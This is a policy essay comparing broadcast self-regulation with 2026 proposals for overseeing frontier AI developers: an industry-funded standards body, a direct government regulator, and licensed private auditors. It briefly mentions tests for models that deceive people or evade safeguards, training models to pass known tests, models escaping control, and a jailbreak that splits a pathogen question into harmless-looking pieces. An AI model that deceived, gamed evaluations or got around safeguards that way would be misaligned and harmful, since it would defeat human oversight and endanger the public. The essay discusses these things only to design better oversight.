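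To be accredited, Nielsen's national television service must disclose its full method and undergo an audit at least once a year. Accountants examine how Nielsen recruits its sample of households, whether the meters work, how it edits the data and how it calculates the ratings. Ernst & Young, which did this work in 2009, had a team that audited only ratings services. An audit report can run to 400 pages. A committee of MRC members reviews a draft with the accountants, and Nielsen can reply in writing. The MRC's staff then recommend a decision and the committee votes. The MRC's chief executive takes the result, with his own assessment, to a larger committee and then to the board, which makes the final decision. Members with a vested interest may join the discussion but not vote.

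The public learns only the decision, because members sign non-disclosure agreements and the MRC cannot publish the findings unless Nielsen and the accountants agree. This secrecy protects Nielsen's methods and probably makes Nielsen more willing to share information with the accountants, but it also means outsiders have to trust the board. They have somewhat more reason to trust it than to trust the SEC's secret reviews of FINRA, because more than a hundred companies with money at stake can read the MRC's reports.

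Accreditation applies to a particular measurement in a particular setting, and a material change in method triggers a new review. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from using the audit of an old model to advertise a new one. It would also require many more audits, since developers change their models far more often than Nielsen changes its meters.

### Nielsen's 19 months without accreditation

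In May 2021 the MRC found that Nielsen had been undercounting television viewing, by an estimated 2% to 6% among adults aged 18 to 49. Customers seem to have raised the problem first, and the MRC then confirmed their complaints. *MRC Votes to Suspend Nielsen’s National and Local Market Accreditation*, by the networks' trade group, the VAB, recounts that the group had been studying Nielsen's data since March 2020 and asked the MRC to revoke Nielsen's accreditation in July 2021. The VAB calculated that each ratings point of undercounting was worth about $39 million in revenue. Its members stood to gain from a higher count, but the MRC's finding suggests that they were right about the undercounting.

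Nielsen tried to pre-empt the decision by asking for a "hiatus" in its accreditation on 11 August, one day before the MRC's television committee was due to meet, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Statement on Accreditation Status of Nielsen’s National Television Service* (2021). The committee referred the matter to the board, and the MRC gave Nielsen the 30 days' formal warning that its rules require before a suspension. On 1 September the board announced that it had voted to suspend accreditation of both the national and local services. Digital TV News' *MRC suspends accreditation of Nielsen local TV services* (2021) gives the board's grounds for a suspension: documented breaches of the standards, or operational problems, that have harmed the service.

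Nielsen replied that the suspension of its accreditation would "not impact the usability of our data" (TheWrap's *Media Rating Council Suspends Nielsen’s National TV Ratings Accreditation*). This was largely right, since a year later the accreditation was still suspended but Nielsen's ratings remained the main currency for buying and selling television advertising, according to Next TV's *Suspension Of Nielsen Accreditation Stays In Place As Nielsen One Launch Nears*.

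The MRC restored the national accreditation in April 2023, after an audit showed that Nielsen had corrected the main problems, but the local services stayed suspended. The MRC's *MRC Reinstates Accreditation of Nielsen National Television Service* (2023) attributes some of the original problems to the pandemic. It also says that two promises from Nielsen were critical to the decision, one to improve its estimate of households that watch only over broadband and the other to tell customers more about the uncertainty in its figures.

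So the sanction got Nielsen to repair its service but did not stop anyone from using the faulty one in the meantime. This limit was clearer in an earlier case. In May 2004 the MRC refused to accredit Nielsen's new local meters, and Nielsen introduced them in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago that summer anyway. This may be tolerable for television ratings, because a bad count only sends money to the wrong companies. An AI auditor with the same powers could refuse to pass a model but could not stop the developer from releasing it.

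The MRC does at least use its power to revoke and refuse accreditation. In September 2026 it revoked Nielsen's accreditation for radio measurement in Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Jacksonville (Coats, 2026, *Nielsen PPM Accreditation Revoked in Four Major Markets*). It also refused accreditation in 18 other markets (Jacobson, 2026, *MRC Yanks PPM Accreditation From Four Markets*). These markets use the Portable People Meter, a device Nielsen took over from Arbitron. When Ivie testified in 2009, Arbitron was already selling its ratings in markets where the MRC had not accredited them.

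Unlike the NAB, the MRC has had no trouble with the Justice Department, which reviewed its procedures in 1964 and a new code of conduct in 2008 without objecting. The MRC sets measurement standards and does not limit what its members may sell. It also showed officials its procedures in advance, whereas the NAB relied on general expressions of goodwill.

### A levy with a collector in the middle

British law makes Ofcom responsible for the standards of broadcast advertising. In November 2004 Ofcom contracted most of this work out to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a private body that had dealt with newspaper and poster advertising since 1962. Ofcom renewed the contract for ten years in 2014, and the ASA still does the work.

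A committee of broadcasters and trade associations writes the advertising code, and Ofcom must approve significant changes. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges complaints under the code, and a separate body, the Broadcast Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Basbof), collects the funding.

The levy is 0.1% of what an advertiser spends on airtime, so a car maker that buys £1 million of television time owes £1,000. The agency that books the time adds the levy to the car maker's bill and passes the money to Basbof. Basbof pools the receipts and funds the ASA without telling it which companies contributed, so the people judging a complaint about the car maker's advert do not know whether the company paid. The car maker has no contract with the ASA to cancel, and it cannot choose a different judge.

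This funding arrangement protects the ASA from any single advertiser, but less well from advertisers as a group. Basbof is itself an industry body, and it knows who has paid. Advertisers can also decline to pay the levy, although they cannot opt out of the code. If enough large advertisers disliked the ASA's decisions, they could shrink its budget by withholding payment together. A compulsory levy would prevent this.

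The secrecy about who pays what would be hard to copy in AI. Thousands of companies advertise on British television, but only six signed the White House accord, so an auditor could guess roughly what each of them paid. A fund for AI audits would have to rely on the other part of the design, a charge set by formula that no developer can reduce or withhold.

The ASA's decisions have force because Ofcom backs them. A broadcaster's licence requires it to stop showing an advert when the ASA says so. If it refuses, the ASA can refer it to Ofcom, which can impose a fine or, in the worst case, revoke the licence. The ASA rarely needs to do this, but broadcasters know that it can.

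Ofcom also kept control of some subjects, including political advertising and the number of advertising minutes per hour, the subject that brought down the NAB's code. In Britain a public authority decides how much advertising the industry may sell, and the private body judges the content of the adverts. An AI scheme could divide the work in the same way, with a government agency deciding whether to delay a release and a private body carrying out the tests.

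### Ofcom takes a job back

The Authority for Television On Demand (ATVOD) began as an industry association. In March 2010 Ofcom designated it to regulate the programmes on video-on-demand services, under a law implementing European rules. Services had to notify ATVOD that they existed and pay it a fee. ATVOD could find a service in breach and order it to comply, but only Ofcom could impose a fine. In 2013 Ofcom fined Playboy £100,000 after ATVOD found that children could too easily reach pornography on its sites.

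ATVOD's legal authority covered services that resembled television, and it had to decide which ones did. It ruled that the video section of The Sun newspaper's website qualified, but the publisher appealed and Ofcom reversed the ruling in 2011. The definition of a frontier model will cause similar disputes, since a company just outside it pays nothing and undergoes no audit.

In October 2015 Ofcom announced that it would end ATVOD's designation, and it took over the work at the start of 2016. It said that a single regulator for broadcast and on-demand programmes would be more effective than two, and did not accuse ATVOD of misconduct or of favouring the industry. The case is therefore good evidence that a government can take its powers back without a crisis, but weak evidence that governments detect captured regulators.

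This was easy because the law let Ofcom withdraw the designation without going back to Parliament, and because Ofcom already employed people who regulated television programmes. The SEC could also withdraw FINRA's recognition without new legislation, but it doesn't have enough staff to take over FINRA's work. For AI, the power to withdraw recognition from a private body would be of little use unless CAISI or another agency could take over the testing immediately. Ofcom left advertising on the same video services with the ASA, so it was not rejecting private regulators in general.

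### Where broadcasting is a poor guide

A broadcaster's output is public, so anyone with a clock could have checked whether a station was showing too many commercials, and British viewers alert the ASA to adverts by complaining. The evidence about an AI model is mostly private, so a body that waited for complaints would miss much of it.

The MRC is the closest parallel, because ratings companies also keep their methods secret and an auditor needs internal access to check them. But the networks had Nielsen's figures and a strong financial reason to study them, and they helped expose the undercount. An AI auditor would have less outside help of this kind. A business that buys access to a model can tell whether it writes good code, but probably not whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

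Broadcasters also need a licence. The FCC and Ofcom could stay in the background because every station knew the regulator could take it off the air. US developers need no federal licence to train or release a model, so a developer that ignored a private auditor could go ahead unless its customers objected, much as Nielsen could in 2004.

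## Setting up one industry-funded body under a government supervisor

A single self-regulatory organisation (SRO) could have the kind of power over frontier developers that regulators have over broadcasters through licensing, if the law required every developer to join it and pass its tests before selling a model in the United States. Four plans for such a body appeared between April and July 2026. All four would have a federal agency supervise the body, but they differ on who would join, who would sit on the board and how soon the tests would become compulsory.

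### Four plans and their gaps

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to create a Standards Body. Developers would share each frontier model with it up to 30 days before release. Its staff would test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The staff would update the tests perhaps every quarter. At first they would consult the developers, but eventually the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

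Sharing would be voluntary until the tests had proved "effective and robust", after which no frontier model could enter the US market without passing them. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had met this standard, so the voluntary stage could last indefinitely. He also sets no minimum length for the review, so a developer could hand over its model two days before release and still be within "up to 30 days".

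Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published 19 days earlier, calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and a professional audit firm would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The auditor would review a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, which are technical summaries of a model. The developer could respond to the findings before the report was finalized and sent confidentially to the FARO. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once the FARO had adopted technical standards. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, says in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that the audits would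 be voluntary.

An auditor who reads only predefined documents can tell whether a company followed its procedures, but would probably miss a bad test result that the company left out of them. FINRA's examiners made a similar mistake when they relied on brokers' own data.

The Treasury-backed body would report to the SEC, according to the Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. In a less familiar arrangement, financial firms, which fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, would set safety standards jointly with the AI companies. Their involvement could help, as advertisers' involvement helps the Media Rating Council, because banks would suffer if the cyber tests were weak. But banks have no special reason to care about the pathogen tests. In July officials were still deliberating over the plan, and Trump had not reviewed it.

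Thomas's design is by far the most detailed. The body's staff would audit developers from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and a model would have to pass safety tests even if the developer meant to use it only internally. Hassabis' review and Google's attestation both depend on a release, so neither would catch a dangerous model that a company kept for its own use.

| | Hassabis | Google | Treasury-backed plan | Thomas (July version) |
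|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Developers whose models pass certain benchmarks | Developers of a frontier model, with 10²⁶ training operations as a first test | Blank | Developers of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more |
| Supervisor | Blank | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | SEC | A new regulator inside Commerce, made from part of CAISI |
| Board | Mostly independent, with industry, government and open-source members | Independent and industry members, in unstated numbers | Blank | Independent members outnumber industry by two or three |
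| Check before release | The body tests the model | The developer attests; tests come later | Blank | The body tests the model, including models for internal use |
| If the body stalls | Blank | Blank | Blank | The supervisor sets a deadline, then writes the rule |
| Foreign models | Same tests | Same standards, with mutual recognition between countries | Blank | Same rules, but no vote |
| Open-weight models | Same tests | No separate rule | Blank | The supervisor keeps a register of cleared models |

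None of the published plans states what result would fail a model. Nobody yet knows how to set that threshold with confidence, so even a well-designed board could end up relying on a bad test. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, that models soon reach the top of the standard benchmarks, and that evaluators often report results without their uncertainty.

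### Who must join

Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold by July. Google would use the same figure as a placeholder. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes a different kind of regulator, sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, but would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

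A common rule of thumb for training operations multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on), and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would take about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Anthropic's rules would cover this model if its developer were large enough, but Thomas' rules would not. Training the model on twice as much text would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and bring it under both sets of rules, whether or not it had learned anything dangerous.

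Thomas and Google both accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger, and want to replace it with a test of what the model can do. Hassabis would use benchmarks from the beginning. This is better in principle, but somebody has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply to a model, and a developer that would rather not join has little reason to test thoroughly. Before training starts, a developer already knows roughly how much computing it will use, so a threshold based on the number of computing operations is a sensible way to begin, provided that someone can change it. Thomas would also let the supervisor designate individual companies that had plainly arranged their affairs to stay just outside the rules.

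Who can change the membership threshold probably matters more than where it is first set. Hassabis would leave the benchmarks to the body, and Google would give the job to either the body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that does not regulate. Thomas gives it to the supervisor, with advice from the body, because the threshold determines both who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. Otherwise, existing members would decide who gets to vote.

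### Which agency supervises

The supervisor in Thomas' proposal would approve the body's rules or send them back, approve its budget, hear appeals, examine the body, and act directly against a developer if the body failed to. Much of this work requires people who understand AI models.

The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organizations since 1934, so it already knows the procedures for overseeing one. It lacks the technical staff and the arrangements for handling classified material needed to judge a test for cyber or biological weapons. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA's examiners have never found secrets that matter to national security. A body with early access to every developer's models would soon find such secrets and become a prime target for spies. The SEC rechecks some of FINRA's examinations, but it could not recheck a bioweapon test without hiring or borrowing a new workforce.

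In April, Thomas wanted Congress to create a new agency, partly so that CAISI could keep its existing job. By July he had decided that this was the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years. He now proposes splitting CAISI, which is part of NIST. The people who test models before release and coordinate with other agencies would become the supervisor, leaving NIST but staying in the Commerce Department. CAISI's work on standards, international coordination and the capabilities of foreign adversaries would remain at NIST.

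CAISI's weakness is that it would have to grow from a small testing unit into a regulator. Commerce also tends to promote the industries it deals with. Thomas replies that any agency will now follow the party in power, because the president can remove the heads of even formally independent ones, so expertise is a better reason to choose an agency than independence.

Thomas dismisses the other candidates because the Federal Trade Commission and the FCC have political baggage, the Treasury is too far from the technology, and committees of several agencies have proved cumbersome. He thinks the Energy Department would see every question as one about energy. He seems to dismiss Energy too quickly, because it oversees most of the national laboratories, which Hassabis wants to help with security-related tests. But the department has little experience of regulating an industry, as Thomas also notes.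 CAISI looks like the best place to start, provided Congress pays for it to grow. The SEC would be a reasonable choice only if another agency did the technical checking, and the two could then blame each other for a failure.

### Counting votes on the board

Since the supervisor would follow the politics of the day, Thomas relies on the board for independence. He proposes that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three, and cites FINRA's 12 public and 10 industry governors as precedent.

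If one of the 12 independent governors sides with the 10 from industry, the vote is tied at 11 to 11. A tied motion normally fails, so industry needs only one independent vote to block a new safety rule. With two, it has a 12 to 10 majority and can pass its own rules.

| Independent governors who side with industry | Board of 12 independent and 10 industry | Board of 13 independent and 10 industry | Board of 12 independent and 4 industry |
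|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12–10 | 13–10 | 12–4 |
| One | 11–11 | 12–11 | 11–5 |
| Two | 10–12 | 11–12 | 10–6 |
| Four | 8–14 | 9–14 | 8–8 |
| Five | 7–15 | 8–15 | 7–9 |

Each independent governor who votes with industry cuts the independents' lead by two. With 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, one defection produces a tie and two give industry the majority. A thirteenth independent governor would prevent that tie, but two defections would still give industry the majority. FINRA's chief executive holds a 23rd seat and could break a tie, but Thomas does not say whether the head of the AI body would vote. If three of the 12 independent governors missed a meeting, industry would have a 10 to 9 majority even with no defections.

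The arithmetic depends on industry governors voting together, which they often would not. Thomas expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised, since each rule costs some companies more than others. But some developers have a stake in each other's success, through investments such as Google's in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI. The public most needs a secure majority on rules that cost every developer money, such as a longer test period, because all developers would have the same reason to vote against them.

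Thomas also changed his mind about industry's seats. In April he gave one to each member company, but in July he preferred to have the members elect their governors jointly, because a governor who answers to several companies is less able to push a rule that helps only one. He would allow one seat per founding company for a transitional period if politics required it. But with only about a dozen members and ten industry seats, nearly every company could elect its own person even in a joint election.

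A smaller industry group would be more consistent with his reasoning. With 12 independent and four industry governors, industry would need five independent governors to vote with it to win a majority. Developers might object to paying for a body they could not control. But they would still contribute their knowledge, because Thomas would have them lend staff to the technical committees that draft the rules, and those staff don't need board votes.

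### How an independent majority can drift

The value of even a large public majority depends on who holds the seats. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about FINRA called "composition drift", in which the public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and the board moves away from the public's priorities, while the official count of seats stays the same.

Suppose a biosecurity professor with no ties to any developer joins the AI body's board, and two years later a developer funds her laboratory. Another independent governor begins advising an investment fund that owns AI shares, and a third hopes to work for a developer when his term ends. The board still formally has 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, but three of the 12 now have a reason to avoid a fight with industry, which needs only two of their votes for a majority.

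Hassabis wants leading technical experts on the board, and he told Axios that these might include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Eminence is not much protection against drift, since two of the three researchers who shared the award for deep learning worked for years at large AI companies, Geoffrey Hinton at Google and Yann LeCun at Meta. Thomas thinks governors need to understand AI but would rather have people with the judgement and combativeness of an activist investor, since the staff would do the technical work. He is probably right, because the board's hardest job would be saying no to a rich company.

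He would define independence as FINRA does, by a governor's business ties to members. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. These rules protect a governor who angers a president or company. But long terms also give conflicts more time to develop, and the decision about a compromised governor is left to colleagues who may have conflicts of their own. It would help if the supervisor reviewed each governor's finances every year and governors were barred from working for a developer soon after leaving the board. The published plans include neither measure, although New York's A. 11636 has a similar ban for the employees of private verifiers.

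Thomas' nomination process could make the problem worse. A committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto anyone they approved. Thomas wants independent governors whom industry respects, but any five of the ten industry governors could block a candidate they expected to be strict. If three independent seats fell vacant and the industry governors rejected every replacement, they would also control the board 10 to 9. Congress could fix this by letting governors stay until their successors arrive, or by no longer requiring the industry governors' approval.

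There would be no sitting independent governors to approve the first ones, so somebody else has to choose them. Thomas suggests that the statute either name them or set up a selection committee with people from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics.

To limit the harm a compromised board could do, Nguyen and colleagues would separate the work of defining "safe" from the testing equipment and the evaluations, and fund the definitions entirely from outside the industry. The board might still apply a standard leniently, but it could not rewrite it.

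### If the body stops writing rules

Under Thomas' plan, technical staff would draft the rules, the board would approve them and the supervisor would have the final say. Separate enforcement staff would carry out the audits and tests. Each developer would also name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee that could go directly to the board. Thomas takes the idea for this committee from the electricity industry's SRO. An engineer who saw a danger that her employer preferred to ignore could report it elsewhere. She might also need a licence from the body to sign off a test, which would make her personally accountable.

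In Thomas's example of how such a rule might work, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a biological-risk test has to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model without finishing the process, the body can suspend the model and fine the developer.

But the body might stop after its first set of rules because, as Thomas observes, an SRO does best for its members by writing one set that satisfies the statute and no more. His remedy combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity SRO to propose a standard on a particular matter but, according to Thomas, can do nothing if the response is inadequate. The SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules itself. The AI supervisor would request a rule by a statutory deadline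 and write its own if the body's answer was late or poor.

This threat should work if the supervisor has people capable of writing the rules, because developers would much rather write the rules themselves than have the supervisor write them. If CAISI could not draft a competent biological test, the body could safely ignore its deadline. A supervisor could also abuse this power by taking over rule-writing for political reasons. Thomas would therefore limit the supervisor's edits to listed subjects and require it to take public comment on its requests, give reasons for its decisions and submit to court review.

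### Foreign and open-weight models

A strict US body would achieve little if customers could switch to a model it had never tested. The problem is hardest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Claims Journal reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in July, rivalled more expensive American systems. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities.

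Thomas would apply the rules to foreign developers without giving them a vote. Their staff could not get security clearances for the most sensitive tests, and he does not think Congress would or should let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market. Foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

For a foreign model that stays on its developer's computers, the law would bar cloud companies, resellers and other businesses from offering access until the body had certified the US version. A determined individual could still reach the model over the internet. Thomas accepts this because businesses account for most use of AI and much of the risk. Businesses may account for much of the risk of cyberattacks on company systems through badly built software, but the argument is less reassuring for biological weapons, because an attacker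 is unlikely to buy access through a corporate account.

Open-weight developers have little reason to cooperate, so Thomas puts the duty on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The supervisor would test open models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. If a model failed, whoever had submitted it could fix it and pay for another test. Businesses could deploy an open model only if it was registered, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not retrained it to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities. The supervisor would write these rules without the SRO, which has the advantage of preventing companies that sell closed models from setting the terms for their free competitors. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board.

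A register would influence hospitals and banks, which cannot easily hide what software they run, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. A US body might therefore hold back an American model while an equally dangerous foreign one remained available. This is the sceptics' best argument against pre-release checks. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the Chinese model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots", including through the push for government approval. The argument is weaker when a model is well ahead of the open ones, because holding it back keeps its abilities out of circulation for a while.

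Google hopes that other governments will eventually recognise the FARO's approvals if theirs are recognised in return. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards. Foreign governments might trust the FARO's approvals more if the supervisor, a public agency, repeated some of the tests and shared the results with them.

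### Rules that suit large developers

The largest developers might also use the body to keep out smaller ones. Thomas argued in April that this danger is smaller in AI than among brokers, because compliance adds little to the billions of dollars a frontier model already costs in computing. New companies and their investors could also object to a harmful rule during public comment.

He is right about the cost of paperwork, but a rule can apply to everyone and still favour large companies, as the US broadcasters' rule on short commercials did. In AI, the body might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. That would be easy for a company that runs its model on its own computers but impossible for an open-weight developer. A compulsory 30-day wait would be a nuisance for Google, but a start-up with a single product might have nothing to sell for that month.

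Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and academic researchers. He also thinks the label "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. That prestige has a drawback, because customers may come to treat the label as a mark of quality, and a small, careful developer could not earn it without building a more powerful model.

Thomas would include start-ups that build frontier models so that they can vote. One vote among a dozen would not stop a bad rule, so small developers would depend mostly on the independent governors and on the supervisor's control over which developers are members. Independent governors might well see an unfair rule as a safety measure, since its sponsors would describe it as one. The body should therefore have to publish its evidence that a rule reduces risk and explain why a less restrictive rule would not be enough.

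### Starting before Congress acts

Only Congress can make developers join, make the rules binding and turn CAISI into a full supervisor. But Thomas thinks the president could start sooner by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. They would form an early version of the body, with protection from antitrust law. This body would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and the government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the approved guidelines. The antitrust protection would matter because, in court, general encouragement from officials did not shield the US broadcasters from antitrust law.

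Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of 2026, and told Axios that the administration's response had been "very positive". By mid-October the administration had not published even its voluntary testing framework, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). In early December the companies in the White House accord were preparing to hire their own auditors, a much weaker arrangement than the body Hassabis wanted.

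### A government regulator that can block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes a government regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. To prevent abuse, this power would cover only those four risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic also proposes fines based on a company's worldwide revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations.

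His proposals became more demanding during the year. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, as some bank supervisors do. Amodei also wanted developers to agree on limits to the speed of AI progress, and conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

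Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that the November plan would also let the government stop a company from training a model, and describes the result as close to a licence to train. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials could not make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret. Axios reports that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its frozen models in June, with no established rules to follow.

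The main advantage of a direct regulator is that developers would have no vote on its rules, so nobody would need to count defectors or worry about how a nominating committee chose the public's representatives. Voters could also hold the president and Congress responsible for what the agency did. But the agency would have nothing like the SRO's board to protect it from the president, and a government that disliked a developer could use safety as an excuse to block its models. An SRO's supervisor could also do this to some extent, though it would have to work around the SRO's own findings.

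Both camps have a commercial interest in the choice. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. A slower race would suit the company in the lead. Hassabis works for a company that would help elect the SRO's board.

Both designs leave room for government and private bodies to act. Amodei would let either an agency or authorised private organisations carry out the tests, and Thomas would let the supervisor act directly against a developer for major violations, including by suspending a model. They disagree mainly about who first writes the rules and whether developers get a vote. They may also disagree about state law. Thomas presents an SRO as a political bargain in which safety advocates get enforceable rules and industry gets uniform ones, perhaps with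 a federal law that overrides the states. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's passages on both points with approval.

Thomas argues against a direct regulator on the grounds that Congress rarely gives an agency the pay and speed that AI would require. His point is strong for salaries of $1 million, but he overstates the rest, because the federal regulator of national banks already charges the banks for its work and sets its own pay scales, though it pays far less than $1 million. He also notes that even the European Union's AI Act, the most ambitious example of direct regulation, leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. The FAA similarly lets aircraft makers' own employees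 do much of its certification work, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Amodei's alternative of authorised private testers could avoid the pay problem, since private firms can set their own salaries. Thomas objects that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to check whether the firms' results were valid, duplicating their work. He would either have a single body do the audits or keep the private auditors and judge them by their procedures. The objection is weaker if officials retest only a sample, but the government would still need some experts who can tell a good bioweapon test from a poor one.

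## Licensing and accrediting private auditors

Government could approve many private auditors, instead of building one body, and let developers choose among them. Officials would assess the auditors, who would assess the models. The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) introduced in late July. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs).

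The FRONTIER Act is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and it does not appear to have moved since. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

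### Where the idea came from

In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. Government would set the results it wanted and license private companies to regulate AI developers, and each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. They expected competition to make the private regulators inventive and the threat of losing a licence to keep them honest.

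California's SB 813 proposed a version of this in 2025. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a bill under which private bodies called MROs would have certified AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have gained a legal presumption in its favour if sued over harm. By January 2026 the bill called these bodies IVOs and included a state commission to oversee them. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the campaign group Fathom as the bill's source. Under another version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum standards for obeying the law and advanced standards for exceeding it.

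Legislators dropped the commission, the two sets of standards and the legal presumption before they passed the bill. Under the enacted text, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The presumption would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. Without it, developers will probably hire an IVO only if a law or an important customer requires it.

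### Applying for a licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the FRONTIER Act became law to write the licensing rules. A firm that wanted a licence would then submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe fixes and check that a developer had made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date as models changed. The firm would also list its subcontractors and give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. If its staff understood machine learning but not microbiology, for example, it could hire a specialist laboratory for the bioweapon tests. The laboratory would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality, and the firm would remain responsible for the result.

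Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that Tarn had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary would also have to find every element of the plan adequate to "ensure" that the models Tarn assessed achieved acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control.

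No testing plan can ensure this with today's methods. An Under Secretary who read "ensure" literally would license nobody, so in practice the word would have to mean something like "make reasonably likely". Courts might eventually decide how loosely an official could interpret it.

The bill also lets the Under Secretary decide most of what independence means. The rules must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. But the bill does not settle whether a former OpenAI researcher could lead an assessment of OpenAI, or whether a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would count as independent. It bars the less important compliance auditors, described below, from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting fees that depend on the result. Section 5, which governs IVOs, has no such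 ban, so the Under Secretary would have to add one.

Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise the office on granting and revoking licences, since it could not employ specialists in everything. Biologists might review Tarn's pathogen tests, and security researchers its cyber tests. However, the bill has no conflict-of-interest rule for panel members, and many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer or taken money from one.

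### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence on finding any of these:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence, for example because a developer's main investor has bought it.
- Models that it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
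- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- The IVO has broken its duties under section 5, for example by submitting its reports late.

An IVO has a defence against losing its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unsafe. Suppose Tarn reports that a developer's safeguards fail when a user splits a question about pathogens into harmless-looking pieces, and recommends a filter that reads the whole conversation. The developer releases the model without the filter, and someone exploits the weakness. Tarn can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the weakness in a report, that its proposed fix was adequate, and that the failure came from the developer's inaction rather than a flaw in Tarn's work.

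This is fair to an auditor whose client ignored it, but it also gives Tarn a reason to list every weakness it can imagine. A report with a hundred warnings would protect Tarn but be nearly useless to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to make IVOs rank their warnings by seriousness.

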